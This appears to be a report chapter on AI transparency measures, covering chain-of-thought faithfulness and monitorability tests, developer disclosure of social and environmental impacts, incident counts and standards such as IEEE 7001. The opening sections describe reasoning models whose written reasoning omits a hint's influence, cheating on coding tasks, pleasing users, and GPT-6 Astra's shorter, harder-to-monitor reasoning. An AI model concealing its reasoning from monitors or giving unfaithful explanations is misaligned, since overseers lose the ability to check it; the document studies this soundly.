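Each test detects a different problem, so a model can pass one and fail another. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of reasoning models, reviews earlier work and notes that faithfulness depends jointly on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. One earlier study found reasoning models substantially more faithful than other models, but it used only one type of hint on one set of multiple-choice questions.

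Hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests models without them. Giving the same answer to contradictory questions is one sign of unfaithful reasoning. If a model answers "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and "yes" again when the rivers are swapped, at least one of its justifications can't be sound. Reasoning models also did better than others on this test, but were still not entirely faithful.

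Even faithful reasoning doesn't always help someone check a model, because it may leave out the important fact or be too technical to judge. Researchers therefore separately measure monitorability, which is how well an observer, usually a second AI model called a monitor, can work out something specific about what the model did.

Li and colleagues show that evidence for faithfulness is not evidence for monitorability, or vice versa. Their security study found some evidence that the model's internal activity matched its reasoning, but the jury did badly. In a second study, they added hints that appealed to authority, and a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed. However, a simple rule using only the final answers did equally well, and seven analyses of the model's internals found no compact cause. The monitor's success therefore didn't show that the reasoning was faithful,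 or even that the monitor had needed the reasoning.

### OpenAI's measurements

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) probably contains the largest set of monitorability tests published that year. It has 13 evaluations of three types, covering 24 environments. In some, the researchers change something, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to judge whether the change influenced the answer. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that needs a particular theorem, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In the rest, the monitor has to predict something about the output that the researchers can reliably measure, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

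The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores monitors by multiplying two rates:

score = true positive rate × true negative rate

If a monitor catches 80% of the cases in which a hint mattered and clears 90% of the others, it scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.25. One that flags every case scores 0 because it clears none.

In December 2025, OpenAI reported that most leading reasoning models were fairly monitorable. In almost every setting, monitors did much better when they could see a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and final answers. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, did not seem to reduce monitorability much, although OpenAI had examined only two training runs. The worst results came from a test of whether models' reasoning shows that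 they are trying to please the user.

The picture was worse by September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. It tested Astra with the same suite, plus three environments it had added for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which now acted as the monitor. The system card compares the two models at similar lengths of reasoning:

| What the monitor could see | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
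| Reasoning only | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap when reasoning was long |
| Actions and final answers only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

Astra's reasoning was less informative mainly because it was shorter, and more often empty or nearly empty. On most tests, the gap largely closed when Astra wrote more, but on the "Patient Opinion" questions its reasoning still did not disclose the hint's influence. Its final answers to those questions, however, acknowledged the hint more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. A single faithfulness score would not have shown this difference between Astra's reasoning and its final answers.

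Some of the detailed results are weak. In a test of whether models get the user's consent before acting, OpenAI's reviewers found that most of the monitor's apparent misses came from disagreements between the monitor and the grader. OpenAI also reports results for tests with as few as three positive cases, where one case changes the true positive rate by 33 percentage points. The overall decline is more reliable because it appears across many tests and OpenAI has no obvious reason to exaggerate it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the decline among the most important facts about the launch.

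*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) examines two proxies for monitorability: how well models can solve problems without written reasoning, and how far they can control what they write in it. Models that predict text better also tend to reason better without writing, and reinforcement learning can increase their control over what they write. The paper concludes that more intelligent models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning. This is a less reassuring view of training than OpenAI's in December 2025, although both proxies are imperfect.

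Google DeepMind has also said that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier models, but that its reasoning is still legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, but its scores for unfaithful reasoning have been improving.

### A proposal to disclose the results routinely

These measurements are useful to outsiders only if developers publish them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that asked developers to do so, as Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out. The November 2026 version of *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* turns the idea into five indicators that developers would report with each major model or every quarter:

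| Indicator | What a developer would report |
|---|---|
| Access and architecture | The terms on which qualified outsiders can read the raw reasoning, and design details that help them check whether the model depends on it |
| Naturalness | The average readability of the reasoning, from 0 to 4, according to an AI grader calibrated against human ratings |
| Faithfulness | Results from several tests, such as adding hints and cutting or rewording the reasoning, before and after post-training |
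| Detection | The share of harmful behaviours that the monitoring system misses |
| Uplift | How much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with actions alone |

Each indicator builds on the previous one. A monitor can't use reasoning that doesn't exist or that nobody can read, and unfaithful reasoning may mislead it even when readable. Uplift shows whether the reasoning is worth preserving, because a monitor that does equally well from actions alone doesn't need the reasoning.

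The proposal gives two main reasons for disclosure. First, outsiders could see monitorability declining before a monitor missed something serious. Second, developers would have more reason to preserve monitorability, because a decline would damage their reputation and they could see whether competitors were making the same effort. Astra supports the first reason better than the second. OpenAI disclosed the decline and faced criticism, including from a US senator, but still released the model.

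In the proposal's audit, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each received full marks for uplift and partial marks for the other four indicators. Even the uplift figures are hard to compare, because the companies use different tasks, conditions and measures. The proposal doesn't prescribe particular tests, partly so that developers can adopt better ones as they appear. That is reasonable while methods are changing quickly, but even if all three companies reported every indicator, readers still couldn't tell whose model was easiest to monitor. A small set of shared tests, alongside each developer's own, would make the models easier to compare.

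The indicators also measure symptoms more than causes. Of 21 candidates, outside access to the reasoning scored highest, with 22 of 25 points. Training pressure on the reasoning, the best-documented cause of obscured reasoning according to the proposal, scored only 12 because outsiders can't verify it and companies treat it as highly sensitive. If a model's scores fell, readers might not be able to find out why.

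Developers have good reasons not to publish their models' raw reasoning. Competitors could use it to train their own models, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. The proposal therefore limits access to qualified outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers. Several developers have already shared raw reasoning under agreed terms with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

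Li and colleagues propose a complementary rule that would require researchers to state, with each claim, what they were trying to show, what material they examined, and which steps of the argument they had tested or only assumed. Under this rule, a company that had tested only whether a monitor catches cheating could not present the result as proof that its model's reasoning is faithful.

### Why company indexes seldom include these tests

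The biggest obstacle to these tests is limited access to models and their reasoning. Removal and planted-cause tests inside a model require its weights, which most companies on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index keep private. Tests of written reasoning require the raw text, but many companies show users only a summary, which may omit hesitations and corrections or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Even OpenAI, in its 2025 experiment, compared its own models with only three from other developers, which it chose because their full reasoning was accessible. OpenAI has since released part of its test suite and the code for its score, but not the tests that rely on private or restricted data.

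The results are also difficult to turn into one score per company. Astra's score changes with how long it reasons, what the monitor can see and which model does the monitoring. An index team would have to set all of these for every company, and repeat the work whenever a new model came out. Some products could not be tested this way, since an image generator such as Midjourney's may not write out any reasoning.

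Finally, a system can become harder to inspect even as its developer discloses more about it. Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, but OpenAI was unusually open in reporting this. OpenAI would lose marks on an inspectability benchmark for the decline and gain marks on a disclosure index for publishing it. If an index added the two marks together, OpenAI could get the same total as a company that had an easily monitored model but published nothing about it. An index team could avoid this by giving a point for publishing the results and reporting the results separately.

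## Disclosure about effects on people, work and the environment

Before release, a developer can test whether its model gives men and women different career advice by sending it pairs of questions that differ only in the person's sex and comparing the answers. Other effects depend on who uses the model and how, so they appear only after release. Examples include how many employers use the model to replace junior staff and how many patients trust a wrong answer because it sounds confident.

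Studying these effects requires records of actual use. To find out how often people trust wrong medical answers, for example, a researcher needs to know how many people ask medical questions, how often the answers are wrong and what people do next. The company that runs the chatbot can count the questions and check a sample of the answers, and follow-up messages may give it some idea of what people did. To study job losses, the company can see which tasks people give the model, but only employers know which workers they stopped hiring.

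A company other than the developer often holds the records of how a model is used. If a bank runs an open-weight model on its own machines, only the bank can see what its staff ask. IBM and Writer told the index team that they lack information about how much their business customers use the models, and for what.

Developers could report energy use and the pay of data workers on the day of release. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examines whether they do, among other things. It is the first large-scale study of what developers and outsiders report about social impact, but it leaves out effects that depend on deployment, such as those on trust and inequality.

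### What developers report at release

The researchers collected the reports that developers published with 186 model releases between 2018 and 2025, along with 248 later sources, mostly academic papers and public leaderboards. Independent evaluators produced 211 of the later sources and developers produced 17. In the other 20, developers tested other companies' models alongside their own.

Sixteen volunteers marked the material on seven dimensions, using a scale from 0 to 3:

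- **0:** nothing about the dimension.
- **1:** a vague mention, such as "we check for bias".
- **2:** a concrete result, but with little about the method.
- **3:** enough detail for a reader to understand the result and put it in context.

For energy use and financial cost, a report could score 1 by giving technical details from which a reader could estimate the amount, such as the type of chip and how long it ran. To score 3, it had to give an actual figure and explain how the developer had calculated it.

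The averages below combine the study's quarterly results. In the last column, a source that tests several models counts once for each model.

| Dimension | Average at release (0–3) | Releases with nothing | Outside evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 0.91 | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 0.72 | 65% | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.70 | 67% | 465 |
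| Energy and emissions | 0.66 | 59% | 154 |
| Financial cost | 0.54 | 54% | 164 |
| Privacy | 0.28 | 83% | 162 |
| Conditions of data workers and moderators | 0.12 | 92% | 0 |

Developers averaged 0.77, including what they published later, while outside evaluators averaged 2.64. This comparison is somewhat unfair to developers because a release report that ignored a dimension scored 0, whereas an outside source was in the data only if it had evaluated something. On dimensions that their release reports mentioned, developers averaged about 1.7. That is still well below the outside evaluators' average, but much of the original gap comes from developers omitting dimensions rather than reporting on them vaguely.

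Reporting has also declined, most sharply on the environment:

| Year | Releases | Energy and emissions | Bias | All seven dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 1.71 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 2025 (to September) | 47 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.42 |

This decline may be partly due to the many new developers that entered the sample after 2022. But Reuel and colleagues also found declines within the same companies, including Google and Anthropic. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early models, up to Llama 2, but only vaguely for its latest one. The average for bias rose again in the third quarter of 2025, to 1.09, though that quarter had only 11 releases.

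Some companies do much better or worse here than on the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Google had the highest average of any developer, 1.30, but scored only 41 of 100 on the 2025 index. Writer came second on the index with 72 but averaged 0.14 here, because its one release report did not cover six of the seven dimensions. Much of the difference probably arises because the index team asked companies questions, while Reuel and colleagues looked at what companies published without being asked. Google's average also covers 15 releases, some from years when companies reported more.

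The two methods also score admissions differently. A developer can often earn a point on the index by saying that it has not done something, but a report stating that bias had not been tested would have scored 0 in this study. The researchers found no such report.

Two people marking separately gave the same mark on 85% of 390 items, so the marks seem fairly consistent. But the scale, like STREAM, assesses only the reporting, so a bias test that considers only men and women could still score 3.

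### Why developers report less

The researchers also interviewed ten people with experience of such evaluations. Five worked for companies, two for non-profits, two at universities and one for a civil society group. One company employee said that, in the current political climate, bias is "something we downplay". Another said the environment had become a touchy subject, so companies that don't want to look bad report nothing.

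Sensitive content gets more attention because it is easier to define and because a model that produces hate speech embarrasses its maker. According to one interviewee, companies often run evaluations only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or are required by law.

These explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them is limited. The researchers found the interviewees through their own contacts and showed them charts of the trends before asking for reasons. People who have just seen a chart of falling scores may well come up with an explanation even if it is wrong.

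Still, the explanation based on incentives fits the environmental figures well, because developers knew how to report emissions in 2022 and it has not become harder since. It fits privacy less well, because the researchers also blame a lack of reliable methods there.

### What outsiders can find out for themselves

Anyone who can use a model can test it for bias. A researcher can have it rate hundreds of pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name, then compare the ratings. The developer doesn't have to cooperate or even know about the test.

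Energy use and working conditions leave no such evidence in a model's answers. For Anthropic's models, which are all closed, Reuel and colleagues counted 101 outside evaluations on sensitive content, 36 on unequal performance and 29 on bias, but none on energy or labour.

When a model's weights are open, outsiders can run it on their own hardware and measure the electricity it uses for each answer. The study includes 18 outside evaluations of the environmental impact of Alibaba's models. However, measurements on outside hardware can't show how much electricity Alibaba used to train the models, or how efficiently its own data centres run them.

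Even a developer may not know everything about its own emissions, which depend partly on how the local grid generates electricity. One interviewee said some companies that rent out computing power won't tell customers the postcode of the data centre. An outsider who doesn't know how many chips a developer used is in a much worse position to estimate the emissions.

Outsiders also have little evidence about financial costs. On the study's scale, that evidence averaged 1.0, the lowest score above zero, for each of Alibaba, Anthropic and Google.

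Outside testing also tends to focus on popular models, so models from less prominent developers get little scrutiny of any kind. Developers' own results can also arrive too late to be much use. Fairness results for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 came out a year and a half after the model did, when many businesses had already built products on it.

### Who uses the models, and what happens to jobs

On the 2025 index, companies earned an average of 25% of the points for usage data and 29% for impact. IBM and Writer raised both averages. The other 11 companies averaged 13% for usage data and 18% for impact.

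Writer earned all five points for usage data, even though Wan and colleagues found that no company published detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model. As with energy, a developer can earn points here by explaining what it doesn't know, so a full score doesn't mean that its usage figures are public.

The name of the impact topic is also a little misleading. Six of its seven indicators cover which products use the model and who the users are, including businesses and governments. The seventh is for an assessment of the model's benefits. A company could therefore earn every point for impact without disclosing that its model had harmed anyone. Incidents come under a separate topic, and there is no indicator for lost jobs.

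Wan and colleagues describe Anthropic as a leader in disclosing usage data. The company has published findings from a million consumer conversations and an analysis of the economic tasks people do with Claude. For the first, a model summarised the conversations and grouped similar summaries, so that researchers could study patterns without reading people's messages.

Studies of chatbot usage can show which occupations' tasks people bring to a chatbot, but not what happens to the people in those occupations. If a shop owner asks Claude to write an advertisement, she may have dropped a freelance copywriter, or she may never have been able to afford one. The conversation would look the same either way. Finding out how workers are affected would require combining usage data with employment records, which employers and governments hold.

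Employers also disclose little about how AI may affect the workforce. Partnership on AI's *Companies Are Using AI More Than Ever*, which looks at companies' financial and sustainability reports, found less on the subject than expected.

An index can also miss disclosures that its makers didn't think to ask about. OpenAI has published information on how ChatGPT handles conversations with users who may be in mental distress, and Wan and colleagues say that the company discloses significantly more than Anthropic on effects of this kind. No indicator covers the subject, so these disclosures didn't raise OpenAI's score.

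### How far companies have progressed

Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and other large technology companies founded the non-profit Partnership on AI in 2016. Its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) assesses what 13 organisations make public about their models after release. The report is based on a review of more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. Because the review relied on public documents, it could include Microsoft and Cohere, which had declined to take part in the 2025 index.

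The review covers four practices, which its authors divided into 19 processes, according to Smith (2026), in *Report on foundation model impacts released*. For each practice, it rates the progress of the leading organisations and of the others:

| Practice | Leaders | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing usage information | Significant | Limited or moderate |
| Enabling and sharing research on effects on society | Moderate | Moderate |
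| Reporting incidents and policy violations | Moderate | Limited |
| Sharing user feedback | Moderate | Moderate |

(For usage information, the review's summary rates the others "limited" in one place and "moderate" in another.)

These ratings measure progress between 2025 and 2026, so they can't be compared with scores on the index. An organisation that used to publish nothing could make significant progress and still publish very little. The ratings also come from a body with close ties to some of the companies, although the written findings are fairly critical.

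The public now knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. Partnership on AI found, for example, that developers have warned of risks to entry-level workers but have not published research on the abuse of workers in their own supply chains. It also found that developers put more effort into collecting feedback about security risks than about broader safety concerns.

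This pattern resembles what Reuel and colleagues found. Companies publish most where the information interests customers or reflects well on the product. Figures showing heavy use of a chatbot are good publicity, and even a warning about jobs suggests that the product is powerful.

### Two carbon figures for the same training

Ten of the 13 companies on the 2025 index disclosed nothing about the environmental impact of building their models. The exceptions were IBM, Writer and Meta. AI21 Labs had reported using between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2024, but gave no figure in 2025.

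Meta's disclosure shows why a carbon figure needs an explanation. Its model card for Llama 4, as reproduced in NVIDIA's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, gives two totals for training. One is 1,999 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that converts all greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. The other is zero. Both cover the same two models, Scout and Maverick:

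| Model | Chip-hours | Location-based emissions | Market-based emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 5.0 million | 1,354 tonnes | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.38 million | 645 tonnes | 0 |
| Total | 7.38 million | 1,999 tonnes | 0 |

Either kind of figure starts from the electricity used:

emissions = chip-hours × power per chip × emissions per unit of electricity

Meta gives the power of each chip as 700 watts, so the chips used about 5.17 million kilowatt-hours of electricity (7.38 million hours × 0.7 kilowatts). Dividing the 1,999 tonnes of emissions by this gives about 0.39 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. The result is the same for each model, so Meta seems to have used a single emission rate for both.

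The two totals differ in the last term of the formula. Location-based accounting uses the average emissions of the grids that supply the data centres. Market-based accounting uses the emissions of the electricity the company has contracted to buy. Meta says it matches all of its electricity use with clean and renewable energy, which makes the market-based rate zero.

Both totals are true, but they are useful for different purposes. The location-based figure is better for comparing the training of two models, because a company can't reduce it just by signing a contract. The market-based figure gives Meta credit for paying for clean energy, which may lead to more wind and solar farms. Power stations may still have burned gas to train Llama 4. Companies often match their electricity use with clean energy purchases over a whole year, so solar power from a summer afternoon can offset electricity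 that chips used on a winter night.

If a benchmark required only a figure for "carbon emissions", one company could report 1,999 tonnes and another zero for identical training. Meta avoided this problem by publishing both figures. Partnership on AI found that developers report environmental impacts in different ways, and called for standards.

Even the larger figure is an estimate. The copy of the card in Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* explains that the power figure is based on each chip's peak capacity. Chips don't always run at their peak, so the estimate may be too high. But it covers only the time needed to train the two models. If Meta's experiments used as much computing power as IBM's did, the whole project's emissions could be several times higher.

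### What an energy figure per prompt leaves out

Some companies now publish the environmental impact of a typical use of a model. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), a paper from Google, is one of the most detailed examples. It reports that the median text prompt in the Gemini app uses 0.26 millilitres of water and 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, which is less than watching television for nine seconds uses. The electricity figure includes idle machines and data centre overheads as well as the chips that process the prompt.

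This is helpful to someone wondering whether to feel guilty about asking Gemini a question. But it says nothing about Gemini's total electricity use unless we also know how many prompts there are. Suppose every prompt used the median amount. The totals for two assumed volumes would be:

| Prompts per day | Electricity per day | Electricity per year | Water per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 24 megawatt-hours | 8.8 gigawatt-hours | 26,000 litres |
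| 10 billion | 2,400 megawatt-hours | 876 gigawatt-hours | 2.6 million litres |

The figure per prompt is the same in both rows, but the totals differ by a factor of 100. A local authority needs the totals to decide whether its grid and water supply can support a new data centre. Wan and colleagues make the same point and note that most companies don't release their total usage.

Knowing the number of prompts still wouldn't be enough to calculate total energy use, because 0.24 watt-hours is a median. Suppose that 90 of every 100 prompts use 0.24 watt-hours each and the other ten, for long reports, use 5 watt-hours each. The median is still 0.24, but the mean is about 0.72, so multiplying the median by the number of prompts would give only a third of the true total. Google would need to publish the mean, as well as separate figures for images and video, which the text figure doesn't cover,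 and for training.

The paper also reports that the energy used by the median prompt fell by a factor of 33 in one year. Total energy use could still have risen if the number of prompts grew by more than a factor of 33. Carbon emissions per prompt fell by a factor of 44, partly because Google bought more clean energy, so this figure also depends on how the company accounts for those purchases.

### The people who produce the data

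Developers pay people, often through contractors, to write example answers, label data and check outputs for harmful content. Some of this work involves reading violent or abusive material for hours. In Reuel and colleagues' study, only 15 of the 186 release reports mentioned working conditions, and none of the outside evaluations covered them.

On the 2025 index, Writer earned the point for labour practices even though it did not know some of those practices, and IBM earned it because it had acquired no new human-made data. Readers may therefore learn very little about wages from this point.

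Reuel and colleagues suggest that a lack of reliable methods is one reason for the missing disclosures. This explanation seems less convincing for labour than for privacy. Measuring how much personal information a model has memorised is technically hard, but a company or its contractor already knows what it pays people. The researchers themselves list several existing standards for this kind of work, including the Fairwork Principles from the Oxford Internet Institute and guidelines from Partnership on AI.

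A useful disclosure would need more than an average wage. Suppose a developer hires 20 doctors at $100 an hour and 980 labellers at $2 an hour, all working the same hours. The average is $3.96, almost twice what nearly everyone earns. Separate figures for each country and type of work would avoid this, and would be more useful alongside the local living wage. Readers would also want to know how long moderators spend on disturbing material and whether they can get psychological support.

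Outsiders can interview workers to learn some of what developers don't disclose. But a journalist who finds ten badly paid labellers can't tell whether they are typical of a workforce of thousands, because only the developer and its contractors have the full list of workers.

### Counting incidents

The Manila Times (2026), reporting on Stanford HAI's yearly survey of AI, gives 233 documented AI incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. This could mean that AI did more harm, but it could also mean that people noticed or reported more of the harm it did:

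documented incidents = actual incidents × share that someone documents

If 1,000 incidents happened every year and people went from documenting about 23% of them to documenting 36%, the count would rise from 233 to 362. More journalists covering AI could cause that increase even if AI had become no more dangerous.

The amount of use matters too. If people used AI twice as much in 2025 as in 2024 and the share of incidents documented stayed the same, a 55% rise in incidents would mean that each use had become safer on average, though the total harm would still be greater. Determining whether AI use became safer would require usage figures that companies mostly don't publish.

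The same problem makes it risky to compare companies. A company that looks hard for misuse and publishes everything it finds will report more incidents than one that doesn't look. A benchmark that took points away for each incident would therefore give the more transparent company a lower score. The 2025 index avoids this by giving points for disclosure, regardless of the number of incidents.

According to Partnership on AI, developers report child sexual abuse material that users upload or generate, but the public doesn't know how common other kinds of misuse are. Developers also share some security incidents voluntarily, which helps others detect the same threats sooner. They often overlook broader harms to users, possibly in part because security breaches are easier to recognise. Data theft is usually a clear event to report, whereas a user who slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot may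 never file a complaint.

Incident counts would be much more useful if companies also published how they define an incident, how they found the incidents, how serious each one was and how much people used the product during the period covered. A rise would still be hard to interpret if the company had changed its detection methods, but readers would know about the change.

### Privacy and cost

Companies can make almost all the disclosures in this section without publishing any conversations. The number of prompts per day is a single figure, and a breakdown by country or type of task needs only totals. Companies' privacy objection to publishing usage data is reasonable, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal problems. But Partnership on AI concludes that developers that host their own services can track how and why people use them without compromising privacy,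 and Anthropic's study of a million conversations is an example.

Totals can still reveal information about individuals if the groups are very small. A table showing that one person in a village asked about a rare disease might identify that person, so companies should leave out such entries, but this risk doesn't justify withholding the rest of the data.

Wan and colleagues found that Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI don't say in their privacy policies whether or how they remove a user's data from their training data when the user asks for deletion. Disclosing this would help protect users' privacy.

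The objection is stronger for business customers and open-weight models. A hospital may choose a supplier because the supplier can't look at its prompts, and a developer can't count the uses of a model that people run on their own machines. Partnership on AI found that guidance on reporting the impact of open models is hard to put into practice. In these cases, the hospital or a hosting company would have to provide the figures.

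Limited resources are a bigger obstacle to some disclosures than to others. One interviewee in Reuel and colleagues' study called designing new evaluation frameworks "incredibly time consuming", and another said their field lacked the staff. A good study of how a model affects employment or trust could take years, so it would be unreasonable to expect one from every small developer. Reuel and colleagues also warn that reporting requirements could burden small organisations and those in the Global South the most. They suggest standard templates and shared tools for measuring energy use, which would reduce the work.

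But cost can't explain why large companies don't report their energy use. At release, academic developers averaged 1.50 on energy and emissions, non-profits 1.33 and industry 0.59. The academic and non-profit averages cover only 20 releases combined, but these developers generally have far less money than the companies that reported less. For its estimate, Meta did little more than multiply the hours its chips ran by their power and an emission rate, which any company that pays for its own electricity could also do.

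## How standards bodies and laws set what must be disclosed

Meta gave two carbon totals for the same training, 1,999 tonnes and zero, because no rule required it to use a single accounting method. The makers of an index can choose a method for their own scoring almost at once, but getting every developer to report in the same way requires a technical standard or a law, and both take much longer. Wan and colleagues drafted their new list of indicators in about three months, while IEEE, an international association of engineers, worked on its transparency standard for five years.

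### How a standard gets written

Many international standards on AI come from a joint committee of two organisations, ISO and IEC, which work through national bodies such as Germany's DIN. ISO describes six stages:

| Stage | What happens | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | National bodies decide whether to start the project | Three months; a simple majority of the committee's participating members, with at least five supplying experts |
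| Preparation | A working group of experts writes drafts until they agree | None |
| Committee | Participating members comment and vote on the draft | Repeated until they reach consensus |
| Enquiry | All national bodies consult people in their own countries and vote | Three months; two-thirds of participating members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | All national bodies vote yes or no on the final text | Two months; same thresholds |
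| Publication | ISO publishes the standard | None |

Standard Norge's *Opplæringstrinn II*, training material from Norway's standards body, allows up to 36 months for the default route for developing a standard. The shortest route, which goes straight from proposal to enquiry, takes about nine months.

Transparency standards have taken longer than that. AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC DIS 12792* dates the start of the draft of ISO and IEC's transparency standard to February 2022, less than a year before ChatGPT appeared. The enquiry draft came out in May 2024, and ISO published the final text in November 2025, three years and nine months after the start (ISO, 2025). IEEE approved the project for its standard in December 2016, approved the text in December 2021 and published it in March 2022 (IEEE, 2022).

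Once a standard is published, a company can declare that it conforms, or pay an independent body to check and certify that it does. A declaration or certificate is informative only if the standard contains requirements that an assessor can check.

### How a measurable requirement gets weaker

Suppose the first draft of a standard says that developers "shall" report the electricity used in training, in megawatt-hours, to two significant figures. An auditor could check for that figure in a minute. A company that rents its computing power objects that it can't get the number, so the working group adds "where available". A national body then worries about small firms, and "shall" becomes "should", which in ISO's drafting language turns the requirement into a recommendation. After another round of comments, the text recommends "appropriate information on energy use", which nearly any sentence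 about energy would satisfy.

Each of these changes could be reasonable, and some would be improvements. The 2025 index has a similar allowance for developers that rent computing power. But a committee needs votes to pass a draft, so it can't refuse a bad suggestion as easily as an index team can. Suppose 30 participating members vote on a draft, with 21 in favour and nine against. The draft passes the two-thirds test, but even if three other national bodies also vote in favour, the nine opponents cast 27% of all votes, so the draft fails. Its supporters would then have a strong incentive to soften whatever the nine disliked.

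The earlier stages matter at least as much. If the proposal defines the project as a set of terms, the working group has little reason to add minimum disclosures later. Its members officially act as independent experts, not national delegates, but someone has to pay for their time. Those who can spend the most hours drafting have an advantage over those who only comment.

Standards that support EU law face some pressure to be specific. European Commission officials review them with a checklist, under which the text should leave no room for arbitrary choices and tests should be reproducible. In February 2025, about a dozen officials applied it to all the draft standards for the AI Act. One of the main problems they found was the level of detail in the technical requirements.

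### Grading a robot teddy bear

IEEE 7001 is the closest of these standards to a benchmark because it grades systems. It covers "autonomous systems", from robots to software that recommends loans. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which has a scale from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses.

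The drafters had to decide whether to describe good current practice or demand something better. They mostly chose the second. Level 1 is what people would expect of a well-designed system in 2021, and some higher levels needed techniques that researchers were still developing. For robots, a simplified version of two of the scales looks like this:

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
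| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the situation around the robot before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, commands and movements |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if …?" | A log that also includes the reasons for those decisions |
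| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

Each level on the investigators' scale includes the ones below it, but on the users' scale a company can provide the simulation without the manual.

Winfield and colleagues apply the draft to RoboTED, a fictional teddy bear with cameras for eyes, face recognition and a chatbot connected to the internet:

| Group | Level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
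| Users | 1 and 2 | A manual for parents covers hacking, personal data and the risk that a child becomes addicted to the toy; there is also an interactive online guide |
| General public | 1 | The bear announces that it is a robot when it wakes up |
| Safety certifiers | 2 | The bear has a certificate under a European toy safety standard, and certifiers can read how the maker validated it |
| Accident investigators | 2 | The bear has a data log |
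| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | Lawyers can see an assessment of its ethical risks |

The bear's original design had no data log. Winfield and colleagues assume that the maker added one after the risk assessment recommended it. Without the log, the bear would presumably have scored 0 for accident investigators, since even level 1 requires a recording device.

IEEE 7001 keeps the groups separate, which avoids the weighting problems of an index. Averaging RoboTED's grades (taking the higher one for users) would give 1.8, but that number would mean very little. Level 2 is an online guide for users and a risk assessment for lawyers, and there is no reason to think the two are equally valuable.

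A higher level of transparency isn't always better, because it can conflict with privacy. A device that records everything around a teddy bear also records a child's bedroom. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and recommend choosing levels after an ethical risk assessment. In their second example, a company specifies a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals. It sets level 3 for accident investigators. It explains that levels 4 and 5 are unnecessary because the robot has few behaviours and doesn't learn, though an index would still deduct points for leaving them out.

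IEEE 7001 has a very weak rule for compliance. A system complies if it reaches level 1 for one group, so a robot could comply with nothing more than a suitable manual. Winfield and colleagues say that it would be misleading to state only that a system complies, and that companies should give the system's level for every group.

A system meets a level if the required feature is demonstrably present. This test works well for a manual or a data log, but less well for level 3 on the users' scale. In 2021, a robot that could explain its last action was beyond the state of the art, but a toy running a current language model could easily produce an explanation. Such an explanation can sound convincing but omit what drove the answer, as GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning did on OpenAI's "Patient Opinion" questions. The draft defines transparency as the transfer of *honest* information, so a fluent but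 false explanation shouldn't count. But an assessor would need a test of faithfulness to apply that definition, and Winfield and colleagues don't provide one.

### A classification without a score

ISO/IEC 12792, the standard that took nearly four years, has a more modest purpose. ISO/IEC (2025) call it a taxonomy: it names and organises the kinds of information that people might want about an AI system. There are four levels:

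| Level | Examples of information |
|---|---|
| Context | Labour practices, consumer needs, environmental effects |
| System | Intended and precluded uses, limitations, risk management, logging |
| Model | Dependence on other models, hardware, computational costs, data used |
| Dataset | Origin, properties, biases, preparation, maintenance |

The taxonomy covers most of the same subjects as the Foundation Model Transparency Index, including some that developers rarely report on, such as labour. But it doesn't rank systems or set a passing score. Its stated purpose is to help people identify what information they need, and to be a basis for more specific standards for particular industries, technologies or regions.

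Benchmark makers can still use a classification to align their definitions. If two benchmarks used the same definitions, a developer could answer both with one document, and readers could compare the results. The taxonomy also separates the model from the system around it, which would have helped with EleutherAI's complaint that the 2023 index judged a research model as if it were a service.

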